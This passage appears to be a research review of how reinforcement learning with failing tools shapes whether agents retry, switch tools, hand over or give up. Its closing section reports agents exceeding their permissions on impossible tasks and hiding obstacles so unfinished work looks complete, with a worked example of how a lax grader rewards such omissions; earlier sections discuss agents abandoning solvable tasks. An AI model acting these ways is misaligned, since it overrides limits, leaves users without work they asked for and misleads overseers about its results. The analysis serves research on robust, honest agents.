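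The recovery is less likely to carry over. Pixel Reasoner's tool use rose again because practice made its calls more successful, but practice can't prevent the failures of a search engine that fails at random. To isolate the effect of such failures, an experimenter could take a model that already uses its tools well, such as one that has completed Dong's first stage, and make the tools fail at random, but rarely enough that they remain worth using. If the model still abandoned them, lack of skill could not be the reason.

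## Random tool failures injected into training: TravelPlanner and NoisyAgent

Two experiments from 2026 made tools fail at random during training, with opposite results. A travel-planning agent trained with one in ten calls failing did worse afterwards, even though every tool worked when it was tested. A customer-service agent trained on a mix of clean and noisy attempts did slightly better with working tools and made fewer calls when the tools were unreliable.

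### A travel planner with failing tools

In TravelPlanner, a benchmark for AI agents, a user asks for a trip plan, such as three days in Appleton for one person on a $1,200 budget. The agent has six tools that look up cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a local database. A plan succeeds only if it meets all the user's requirements and passes a set of common-sense checks, such as whether every hotel and restaurant is in the database. Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, succeeded 11.8% of the time.

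In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, in groups of eight attempts. Across runs, they varied the probability of a tool call failing from 0% to 10%. A failed call returned a message that the tool was unavailable. They tested each trained agent on 1,000 tasks without injected failures.

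Scores on the clean test changed little when up to 5% of calls failed in training. At 10%, the agent learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final scores were clearly lower on every measure. (An agent of the same size, trained with the same reward and no failures, succeeded 48.2% of the time, up from 12.2% before reinforcement learning.) Frequent failures in training therefore did harm that persisted once the tools worked, but we can't tell whether the agent had become timid, because the study doesn't report how many calls the agents made at each failure rate.

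When each call has a 10% chance of failing, most attempts include at least one failure. The larger model's successful attempts took 9.2 calls on average, and 11.7 on the hardest tasks. If the trained agent made about as many calls, its exposure to failures would be as follows.

| Failure rate per call | Average attempts with at least one failure | Hard attempts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
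| 5% | 38% | 45% |
| 10% | 62% | 71% |
| 20% | 87% | 93% |

The last row is there because some researchers assume much less reliable tools. In ResiliBench, a benchmark by Ao, Min and colleagues, tools have a base success rate of 80%.

An agent could have overcome most of these failures by retrying immediately. The software injected errors independently on each call, so even at a 10% failure rate, a retry would have worked nine times out of ten. But the error message made a momentary failure look like an outage, and the prompt told the agent to treat tool outputs as authoritative and complete. An agent that took both literally would stop using the tool.

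Agents have little room to make fewer tool calls on TravelPlanner. In one published attempt at the Appleton trip, the agent made eight calls. Three found no route by road, and the other five found the two flights, the accommodation, the attractions and the restaurants. If the agent had skipped any of those five, it would have had to omit or invent part of the trip, and either would fail the checks. The earlier example in which a 3-call plan overtook a 12-call plan assumed that the short plan still had a fair chance of success, which is unlikely here. An agent that learned to skip searches on TravelPlanner would therefore lower its reward in training too.

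### Too few successes to learn from

Wu and colleagues explain the drop at 10% by a lack of successful attempts. The agent learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. When an agent succeeds with probability p, the share of groups of eight without a single success is

(1 − p)^8

This is 17% if the agent succeeds 20% of the time and 43% if it succeeds 10% of the time, so halving a low success rate wastes many more groups.

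How much tool failures lower the success rate depends on whether the agent retries. The next table starts from the agent's 12.2% success rate before reinforcement learning, assuming 9.2 tool calls per attempt and equally hard tasks.

| Failure rate per call | Success if every failure is fatal | Groups with no success | Success if the agent retries each failed call once | Groups with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
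| 0% | 12.2% | 35% | 12.2% | 35% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 53% | 11.9% | 36% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 68% | 11.1% | 39% |

If the agent retried each failed call once, successes would hardly become scarcer. So the explanation works only if the agent failed to recover from many of the errors, at least early in training.

Partial credit is a bigger problem for this explanation. This experiment gave one point for passing all the common-sense checks, one for meeting all the user's requirements, and a third point for doing both. Before reinforcement learning, about 32% of attempts would have earned at least one point on the clean test, so only about 4% of groups would have had no reward. If 10% of calls failed and every failure were fatal, the share of groups with no reward would rise to 35%.

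An agent in the same study learned well from such a start. In another run without failures, the researchers rewarded only complete success, so about 35% of groups would have had no reward at first. That agent still reached 46.6% on the test, only 1.6 points below the agent trained with partial credit. A shortage of rewards of that size therefore seems too small to explain a clear drop. The comparison isn't exact, though, because that shortage eased as the agent improved, whereas with fatal failures at 10% of calls, no more than 38% of attempts could succeed however good the agent became.

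Some evidence suggests that a greater shortage of successes does harm. When Wu and colleagues trained an agent only on hard tasks, where successes are rare, it scored 25.9% on the test, compared with 49.9% after training on a mixture. They attribute the lower score to scarce rewards, but the agent also got no practice with the easier tasks that made up much of the test.

A more capable model should have less trouble. The seven-billion-parameter model succeeded 19.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, so about 17% of its groups would have had no successes. But the researchers injected failures only into the training of the three-billion-parameter model. *Planner-R1* (2025), which trained agents on the same benchmark, likewise presents partial credit as a way to train smaller models efficiently.

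### Other explanations for the drop

The penalty for exceeding a length limit, which made Mini-o3 answer too soon, probably had little effect here. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of mask as Mini-o3 for over-long attempts, and their limits were generous. The agent could make 60 calls and use 30,000 tokens, while the larger model's successful attempts averaged 9.2 calls and 10,300 tokens, so a few retries would rarely have pushed an attempt over the limits.

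The slow and unsteady learning more plausibly comes from penalties for bad luck, as in the earlier example of a single timeout. With only eight attempts per group and 10% of calls failing, these penalties add a lot of noise to each update, which could disrupt learning even if the agent's attitude to its tools didn't change.

Tool use can also break down for reasons unrelated to caution. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model whose performance suddenly fell to almost zero. Reinforcement learning had made certain formatting markers too likely, and the model began to combine the marker that opens a tool call with the one that ends a message. The model seemed to retain the underlying skill, because it performed relatively well when tested in a different format. Fine-tuning on examples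 beforehand made this collapse less likely, and Wu and colleagues did fine-tune first. Counting malformed calls at each failure rate would show whether the collapse still occurred in their experiments.

Longer training would help show whether the agent trained at a 10% failure rate had too few successes to learn from or had learned caution. All the runs lasted five passes through the 1,000 tasks. More training at the same failure rate should raise the agent's clean score if it was merely learning slowly, but should leave the score low or reduce it further if the agent had learned to avoid its tools.

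Another test would use a method from Hao and colleagues, who added a correct worked example to the training data whenever every attempt at a task had failed. If this restored the clean score at a 10% tool failure rate, a lack of successful attempts would be the likely cause of the drop.

The benchmark would also help, because it checks separately whether a plan contains invented details, leaves out key information or exceeds the budget. An agent that had learned to skip searches should mostly fail the first two checks, whereas one that was poorly trained in general should fail all three more often. Wu and colleagues report lower scores in both categories, common sense and user requirements, but don't break the drop down by check.

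### NoisyAgent's mix of clean and noisy attempts

Chen and colleagues instead aimed to make agents robust. Their method, NoisyAgent, disrupts customer-service conversations in two ways. A language model playing the user may be vague, contradict itself or add irrelevant details, and tools may return errors, truncated results, misleading information or padding. The underlying task stays the same and can still be solved.

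For each task, the agent makes some attempts with noise and at least as many without. The method scores the two sets separately, so it compares a noisy attempt only with other noisy attempts. If three of four clean attempts at a task succeed and one of four noisy ones does, the method compares the noisy success only with the three noisy failures.

| Attempt | Advantage if all eight are scored together | Advantage if the two sets are scored separately |
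|---|---|---|
| Clean, succeeds | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, fails | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy, succeeds | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy, fails | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Under separate scoring, a success under noise gets three times the credit of a success with working tools, and a failure under noise gets a third of the penalty. If all the attempts with working tools succeeded and all the noisy ones failed, separate scoring would give every attempt an advantage of zero, whereas scoring them together would treat the effect of the noise as a difference in the agent's choices.

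Even with separate scoring, the agent has an incentive to make fewer calls under noise, because the method compares long noisy attempts with short ones, and the long ones run into more fatal failures. But after a call fails, the agent can tell that its tools are unreliable, so it can learn to make fewer calls only in that situation. Its behaviour with reliable tools need not change, because the clean attempts still reward whatever works best there.

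Training starts without noise, and a schedule adds it as the agent copes, judged by the gap between the agent's success rates on clean and noisy attempts. If the agent succeeds in 60% of clean attempts and 52% of noisy ones, the gap is 8 percentage points and the noise stays as it is. Once the gap falls below 5 points, the schedule makes the noise more severe and applies it to more attempts, up to half. A weakness of this rule is that the gap is also small when the agent is bad at the task. An agent that succeeds in only 4% of clean attempts cannot have a gap above 4 points, so on such tasks the noise would keep increasing whether or not the agent could cope.

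### What happened when every attempt was noisy

Chen and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them in six areas, including retail, airline and food-delivery services. They compared NoisyAgent, which is based on GSPO (a variant of GRPO), with ordinary GSPO training. On clean tests, NoisyAgent scored 0.5 to 3 points higher in all twelve comparisons. Under noise, it scored 1.25 to 7 points higher.

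The noisy tests came from AgentNoiseBench, which several of the same researchers helped build. It sorts noise into nearly the same categories as NoisyAgent's training, so some of the advantage under noise may come from practice with familiar problems. The test is also harsher than random noise would be, because Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions of its noise generator to do as much damage as possible to a strong agent while leaving the tasks solvable. Across the models they tested, accuracy dropped by an average of 20.8%, and outright tool failures did more damage than any other kind of tool noise.

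Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the smaller model's success rates on food-delivery tasks, in percent.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Without noise | 16.0 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Clean and noisy attempts, no schedule | 20.0 | 21.5 |
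| Full method | 21.5 | 22.25 |

Putting noise in every training attempt removed most of the benefit of training, and the agent did poorly even when its tools worked. This resembles the TravelPlanner result, where every attempt was also exposed to failures. When training included some attempts without noise, the agent learned to handle noise with no apparent loss of performance when its tools worked.

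The scores imply 100 tasks with four attempts each, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. The schedule's contribution is therefore uncertain, but the harm from putting noise in every attempt is too large to dismiss as chance. That ablation may also have changed more than the share of noisy attempts. The schedule relies on comparing clean attempts with noisy ones, so it can't work without clean attempts, and Chen and colleagues don't explain what controlled the noise in that run. The agent may have faced noise that was too severe too early.

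A lack of successful attempts could have contributed here as well, although NoisyAgent used much larger groups (the paper gives 64 attempts per task in one place and 32 in another). If the untrained model had an 11.75% chance on every task, only 2% of groups of 32 would contain no success. But successes were concentrated in a few tasks. The model solved only 18% of the noisy test tasks at least once in four tries, whereas equal chances across tasks would have given 39%. Even a large group might contain no success on the remaining tasks.

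### Fewer calls and more successes

Chen and colleagues also counted the smaller model's tool calls on retail tasks. The success rates below come from their main results.

| | Calls, noisy test | Success, noisy test | Calls, clean test | Success, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9 | 24.1% | 7.1 | 35.3% |
| Ordinary training | 13.7 | 31.8% | 7.4 | 46.5% |
| NoisyAgent | 11.4 | 36.4% | 6.7 | 47.6% |

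Noise nearly doubled the number of tool calls the untrained model made, and ordinary training barely changed that. Under noise, the agent trained with noise made 17% fewer calls than the one trained without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned to avoid excessive and redundant calls.

The higher success rate can explain very little of the fall in calls, even if failed attempts tend to run longer. NoisyAgent's success rate was 4.6 percentage points higher. For that alone to lower the average by 2.3 calls, failed attempts would have to take 50 more calls than successful ones, which is impossible when the average is 13.7. So the agent must have behaved differently even when the outcome was the same.

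A case study supports the view that the change was an improvement. A user wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders, and the tools occasionally returned errors or corrupted data. The untrained model verified the user's identity, found both orders and got the user's confirmation, but then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the returns. The agent trained with noise reached the same point and processed both. There were 23 retail tasks that only the noise-trained agent solved under noise. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but failed to take the crucial action. On those tasks, training made the agent more willing to act.

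However, Chen and colleagues chose these tasks from the ones the noise-trained agent solved, so the sample is one-sided. If training had made the agent too cautious on some tasks, the evidence would be among the tasks that only the untrained model solved. Because the comparison is with the untrained model, it also doesn't show how much of the improvement ordinary training would have produced.

The noise-trained agent could have given up often despite its average of 11.4 calls. It would have the same average if it made 13.7 calls on three quarters of the tasks and quit after four or five on the rest. Its overall success rate could still rise if it had become better at the tasks it pursued. Quitting a hopeless task would only save calls, so the harmful cases, which count as early stopping, would be those where a retry would have solved the task.

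The agent's messages also became about twice as long as those of the ordinarily trained agent, on both clean and noisy tests, while the amount of reasoning hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed messages reduced the need for tool calls. The agent may also have asked users for information that it would otherwise have looked up. That could be efficient if users know the answer, but a count of tool calls alone can't show whether it was.

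### How to tell caution from efficiency

An agent may make fewer tool calls because it is efficient and skips those it doesn't need, or because it is cautious and skips some that would have helped. Several measurements could distinguish these cases.

| Measurement | If the agent became more efficient | If the agent became more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for information it already has | Fewer | About as many |
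| Necessary facts found before it finishes | As many or more | Fewer |
| Necessary actions completed, such as a return | As many or more | Fewer |
| Next step after a brief failure of a tool it needs | Retries or finds another source | Goes on without the information |
| Success if made to continue after it stops | Little change | Rises |

Researchers could get the first four from records of existing attempts, if they decide beforehand which facts and actions each task requires. They should report the results separately for successes and failures, and include tasks that the agent used to solve but no longer does.

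A fair comparison also has to give both agents the same failures. If calls fail at random, an agent that makes fewer calls meets fewer failures, so it may look better at handling them than it is. Timing matters too, since Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of an attempt usually did more damage than noise near the beginning or end. One solution is to make the first call to each necessary tool fail for both agents and let every later call succeed. An agent that gives up after the first error then misses information that a single retry would have provided.

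The last measurement in the table requires a new experiment. The researchers would save each attempt at the point where the agent stopped, then make the agent call tools a few more times before finishing. They should do the same with ordinarily trained agents, because almost any agent might solve a few more tasks with extra calls. If the extra calls turned 15 of 100 failed attempts into successes for the noise-trained agent, but only 5 of 100 for the ordinarily trained one, the noise-trained agent would be stopping too early more often.

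A useful test would continue each saved attempt twice, once with unreliable tools and once with working ones. If the extra calls helped only when the tools worked, the agent was right to stop under the noisy conditions. If they helped even with unreliable tools, it had been too cautious for those conditions. To check whether the caution carried over to reliable tools, researchers would have to repeat the test on attempts that had been clean from the start. Chen and colleagues found slightly fewer calls and slightly more successes on such attempts, so widespread harmful caution is unlikely there. The clean TravelPlanner attempts would be more revealing, because those agents did worse after training with frequent failures and nobody has reported whether they also searched less.

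## Training agents to retry, switch or stop

An agent that stops after a failed call may be too cautious, or it may be right that the tool won't start working again. If tools fail at random, whether a retry would have worked is a matter of chance, so the agent's decision is hard to judge. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a study from Amazon, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting before each attempt what the agent would have to do to succeed.

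### Three scenarios

The tasks are customer-service requests, such as exchanging an item or changing the address on an order. Software between the agent and its tools assigns each attempt to one of three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the software blocks for the whole attempt | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing | Repeat a call that fails |
| Switch | One of several tools that can do the same job | Use another of those tools |
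| Stop | Every route to a solution | Hand the customer over to a human |

In the switch scenario, for example, the agent might have to look up a product by name because the lookup by product number no longer works.

Every call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of a random fault. In 26% of calls, the agent gets an error message, such as a timeout, and the call has no effect. In another 14%, the call goes through, but the result is incomplete, out of date or wrong, with no warning. The software injects at most five random faults per attempt and never more than two in a row on the same tool, so a third try always works unless the tool is blocked. Chen and colleagues describe the 40% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail.

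### What the reward pays for

The reward for an attempt depends on whether the agent completes the task:

completed: reward = e × r

not completed: reward = 0.3 × (share of required actions done) × r

Here e starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for every turn after the twelfth, to a minimum of 0.3. The factor r is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes the call a fourth time. The rewards for a task with three required actions are as follows.

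| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task in 12 turns | 1.00 |
| Completes it in 16 turns, after some retries | 0.92 |
| Completes it in 12 turns, but makes one call three times | 0.50 |
| Does two of the three actions, then hands over | 0.20 |
| Hands over at once | 0 |

A few retries reduce the reward only slightly if they enable the agent to complete the task. The rule against repetition carries a larger penalty. After two error messages in a row, the third try is certain to work, but making it halves the reward to 0.50. That is still more than the agent can earn by giving up, so it does better to persist.

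Too much persistence was also a problem. Chen and colleagues penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the agent kept repeating itself and training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations.

### Recovery notes helped more than training did

The main agent was Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it on 937 tasks and tested it on 402 others. The untrained model rarely recovered from faults, so training had little good behaviour to reinforce. They therefore added recovery notes to the agent's instructions. The notes list which tools can replace which, estimates of how often attempts succeed after each kind of error, and rules such as retrying at least once and handing over only when retries and alternatives have run out.

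The table shows success rates on the test tasks, in percent. In the last column, the agent has five extra tools that give it other ways to get the same information.

| | Working tools | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained, without notes | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

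With the standard tools, training raised success under faults by 6.3 points, even after the notes were removed. But giving the notes to the untrained model raised success by 16.8 points, so the model could already recover from many faults and mainly needed to be told to try.

A change to the fault limits supports this. The software never failed the same tool twice in a row and injected at most three faults per attempt, so a single retry would have got past any random error message. The untrained model's success rate was still only 23.9%, up from 21.6% under the usual limits in the same test, while the trained agent with notes rose from 43.8% to 52.2%. The untrained model also took fewer steps when its tools failed (10.3 on average) than when they worked (11.9). In one published attempt, the model handed the customer over immediately after its first call returned garbled data, although it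 could have looked the customer up by email address.

It is less clear whether training by itself made the agent more persistent, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many steps the trained agent took without notes. When the agent had notes, training raised its average from 12.8 steps to 13.4 with the standard tools but lowered it from 12.5 to 11.7 with the extra tools. Success rose in both cases, so some of the improvement probably came from better choices rather than more calls.

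The notes lowered the untrained model's success rate from 33.8% to 29.2% in attempts where a tool returned a factual error without warning, although they raised it from 6.2% to 31.2% in attempts with a server error. Training seems to have helped with the factual errors, since the trained agent with notes succeeded in 39.8% of those attempts.

The notes also had an advantage that a deployed agent might lack, because the software updated their estimates after every test attempt according to whether the attempt had succeeded. The updates made only a modest difference. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the untrained model's success rate rose from 23.2% to 37.8% with fixed notes and to 41.6% with updated notes.

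Training with a 40% fault rate did no measurable harm when the tools worked, whereas the TravelPlanner agent did worse after training with a 10% rate. Besides the notes and the cap on faults, the 40% training also differed in giving working tools to half of the 16 attempts in each training group, much as NoisyAgent did. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, and each result comes from a single training run. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, also improved under faults after training, from 33.3% to 37.4% without notes.

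Chen and colleagues also trained the smaller model with ordinary GRPO. It then solved 23.0% of the full set under faults, compared with 23.2% before training. This is only weak evidence that ordinary training can't teach recovery, because they don't say whether tools failed during that run. Success with working tools didn't improve either, even though the agent had trained on most of these tasks, so it seems to have learned very little from the training.

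### Rewards for stopping

Impossible tasks appeared only in the last two of the five training phases, making up 10% of the mix in the fourth and 25% in the fifth. The agent handed over 23.7% of its attempts to a human before the impossible tasks appeared and 33.3% in the later phases.

That rise could be good judgement or growing timidity. Suppose the rate covers only attempts with faults, and a quarter of those are impossible. If the agent hands over 62% of the impossible tasks and still 23.7% of the others, the overall rate is 33.3%, even though it isn't giving up more often on tasks it could have solved. But if the rate also covers attempts with working tools, only an eighth of all attempts are impossible. Handing over every impossible task would then barely account for the rise, so the agent was probably giving up on more solvable tasks too. Chen and colleagues present the figures only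 as a check on the training schedule, and their final tests included no impossible tasks.

They gave no reward for correct stopping, partly because the underlying benchmarks give no credit on a task that the agent can't complete. They also feared that such a reward would encourage the agent to stop too soon. Suppose a quarter of tasks are impossible, the agent solves 20% of the rest, and a correct handover earns as much as a solved task. The agent would then earn a reward on 25% of tasks if it handed over every task, but on only 15% if it attempted them all.

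| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always keep trying, never hand over | 0.15 |
| Hand over every task at once | 0.25 |
| Try first, hand over when nothing works | 0.40 |

The last policy is the best, but it requires the agent to tell a blocked route from one that failed by chance. Handing over immediately takes no skill and already earns more than what the agent was doing, so training could easily settle on it. Lowering the reward for a handover below 0.6 would make immediate handover worse than trying. Training could also reward a handover only after the agent has tried every route, which the software could check because it sets which routes are blocked.

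Because stopping earned no reward, the agent had little reason to learn when to stop. Chen and colleagues score attempts with working tools and attempts with faults together, whereas NoisyAgent scores them separately. When scored together, if eight attempts with working tools all earn 1 and eight impossible ones all earn 0, every impossible attempt gets an advantage of −1, whether the agent stopped sensibly or kept going. Chen and colleagues therefore credit the stopping rule in the notes and exposure to impossible tasks, and don't claim that the reward taught the agent to stop.

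### Learning to give up from tools that work

AgentRobustBench suggests that an agent can get worse at recovering from tool errors even if it never encounters one in training. The benchmark replaces the result of an agent's first call with an error. Zhou and colleagues tested three small models before and after other researchers had trained them with GRPO to make correct tool calls, using examples that contained no tool errors. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model made the right call, either with working tools or on its second try after an error.

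| Model | Working tools, before | Working tools, after | After an error, before | After an error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3 | 70.4 | 36.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8 | 63.8 | 37.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 33.2 |

All three models improved with working tools and got worse after an error. The declines were small, and any one of them could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on worked examples had a much larger effect. A version of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on 4,000 clean examples, without reinforcement learning, scored 59.8% with working tools and 2.1% after an error.

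Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on examples with misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but still no tool errors. Each agent attempted 199 questions once with each of six kinds of error, for 1,194 attempts in all.

| What the agent did after the error | Ordinary training | Training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Made the right call | 386 | 492 |
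| Made a wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| Made no call | 380 | 240 |

After ordinary training, attempts with no second call accounted for 47% of failures. The agent often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed and suggested trying again later. Training with disturbances cut that share to 34%, while wrong calls rose from 53% of failures to 66%. Those percentages make it look as if the agent mostly swapped one kind of failure for another, but the counts are more encouraging. It gave up 140 fewer times, and the net result was 106 more right calls and only 34 more wrong ones. (Not every omitted call was a mistake, since one of the six errors reports invalid credentials.)

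Zhou and colleagues conclude that the disturbances made the agent more persistent in general. The disturbances may instead have prevented some of the damage done by ordinary training. The untrained model made the right call after 37.1% of errors, compared with 32.3% for the ordinarily trained model and 41.2% for the one trained with disturbances. About half of the improvement over ordinary training therefore only offset the decline that ordinary training had caused. Counting how often the untrained model made no second call would help show how much of the persistence was new.

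### Early surrender in larger models

Large commercial models give up early too. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping and finance software, with more than 300 tools and occasional random failures. They call the tendency to abandon a task after a temporary error "strategic defeatism", and found it strongest in GPT-5. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

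| | Successful calls per task | Failed or malformed calls per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2 | 0.7 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 13.0 | 9% |
| People | 10.1 | 0.5 | 94% |

GPT-5.1 certainly stopped early, but tool errors can't be the main reason. It averaged 0.3 failed calls per task, so at most a third of its attempts can have included one, yet it failed 81% of the tasks. Unless that count leaves out some of the injected errors, most of its failures involved no tool error. Li and colleagues also found that models skipped checks because they were overconfident, for example by paying for a shopping cart without looking at what was already in it. Skipping checks would also shorten attempts. The study compares finished models and doesn't test whether training caused them to stop early or skip checks.

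### A reward for calls that execute

Retrying can harm an agent's later performance, because each failed call stays in the text that the agent reads before its next step. Most rewards ignore this effect. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They inserted one to three failed actions into the record of half-finished attempts, without changing the household or the number of actions the agent had left. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less. Deleting a real failure from the record raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points.

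Wang and colleagues therefore trained agents to avoid failed tool calls. Each attempt gets the usual reward for success and a second score, the share of its tool calls that executed. An attempt with no calls gets 0 on the second score, so an agent can't raise it by abandoning its tools altogether. The method computes a GRPO advantage for each score separately, then takes a weighted average of the two.

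Scoring an agent on the share of its calls that succeed teaches it to write better calls if the failures are its own fault. If a tool fails at random, the score can discourage the agent from calling it. Suppose 10% of calls fail whatever the agent does. An agent that decides in advance how many calls to make has an expected share of 0.90, whether it makes three or twelve, so there is no fixed penalty per call. But an agent usually decides after each call whether to make another.

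| Calls so far | Share if it stops now | Expected share after one more call |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Three successes | 1.00 | 0.975 |
| One success, one failure | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| One failure | 0 | 0.45 |

After k successes and no failures, another call lowers the expected share of successful calls by f/(k + 1), where f is the failure rate. This gives the agent a reason to stop before a call fails. After an early failure, the agent instead has a reason to continue, because any further call that is likely to execute raises the share, even if the call is pointless. The score also penalises using a less reliable tool. If an agent splits its calls equally between a tool that never fails and one that fails 20% of the time, its expected share is 0.90, compared with 1.00 if it uses only the first tool.

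Dividing by the standard deviation can make the penalty much larger. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, but one of them hits a timeout and recovers with a retry. Under the usual reward, every advantage is zero. The second score gives the attempt with the timeout an advantage of −2.65, or −1.32 after averaging if both scores have equal weight, as they did in most of the experiments. These values are the same whether one call in two failed or one in twenty. Training would then make every choice in that attempt less likely, including the retry that allowed it to succeed.

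Wang and colleagues don't report how many calls their agents made, so we can't tell whether the agents became reluctant to use tools. Their method beat ordinary training in all six combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it raised Qwen3-8B's success from 31% to 41%, and the gain was consistent across three training runs. Among that model's attempts with at least one error, success rose from 21% to 52%. An agent that had learned to give up after errors would be unlikely to improve this way, although the remaining errors may have been milder.

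The failures that counted against the agents were malformed calls, code that crashed and household actions that the simulator rejected. Most of these were probably the agents' own mistakes, so the experiments don't test the score's effect when tools fail at random. An experimenter could inject random failures and count the further calls that an agent trained with the score makes after an early failure and after a series of calls without failures. If the calculation is right, this agent should stop sooner than an ordinarily trained one when there have been no failures.

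### Obstacles that agents don't mention

Agents can also be too persistent. OpenAI built a test that gives a model hard or impossible tasks and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

A less visible fault is failing to report an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests the company looks for this fault. Counting tool calls wouldn't reveal it, because an agent can make every sensible retry and still present unfinished work as complete.

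A reward for finished work could encourage such omissions, though so could other parts of training. Suppose finished work earns a reward of 1, a missing file makes a task impossible, and a grader that reads only the agent's final report misses the gap 30% of the time. Leaving the gap out of the report then earns 0.3 on average, while admitting it earns nothing. An accurate report of the obstacle would have to earn more than 0.3 to be the better choice. But the more it earns, the stronger the incentive to report an obstacle without trying to get past it. The grader therefore needs evidence of whether the obstacle was real and whether the agent looked for a way around it. In Bench2Robust, the software could supply both facts, because it controls which tools are blocked and has access to every call the agent makes.
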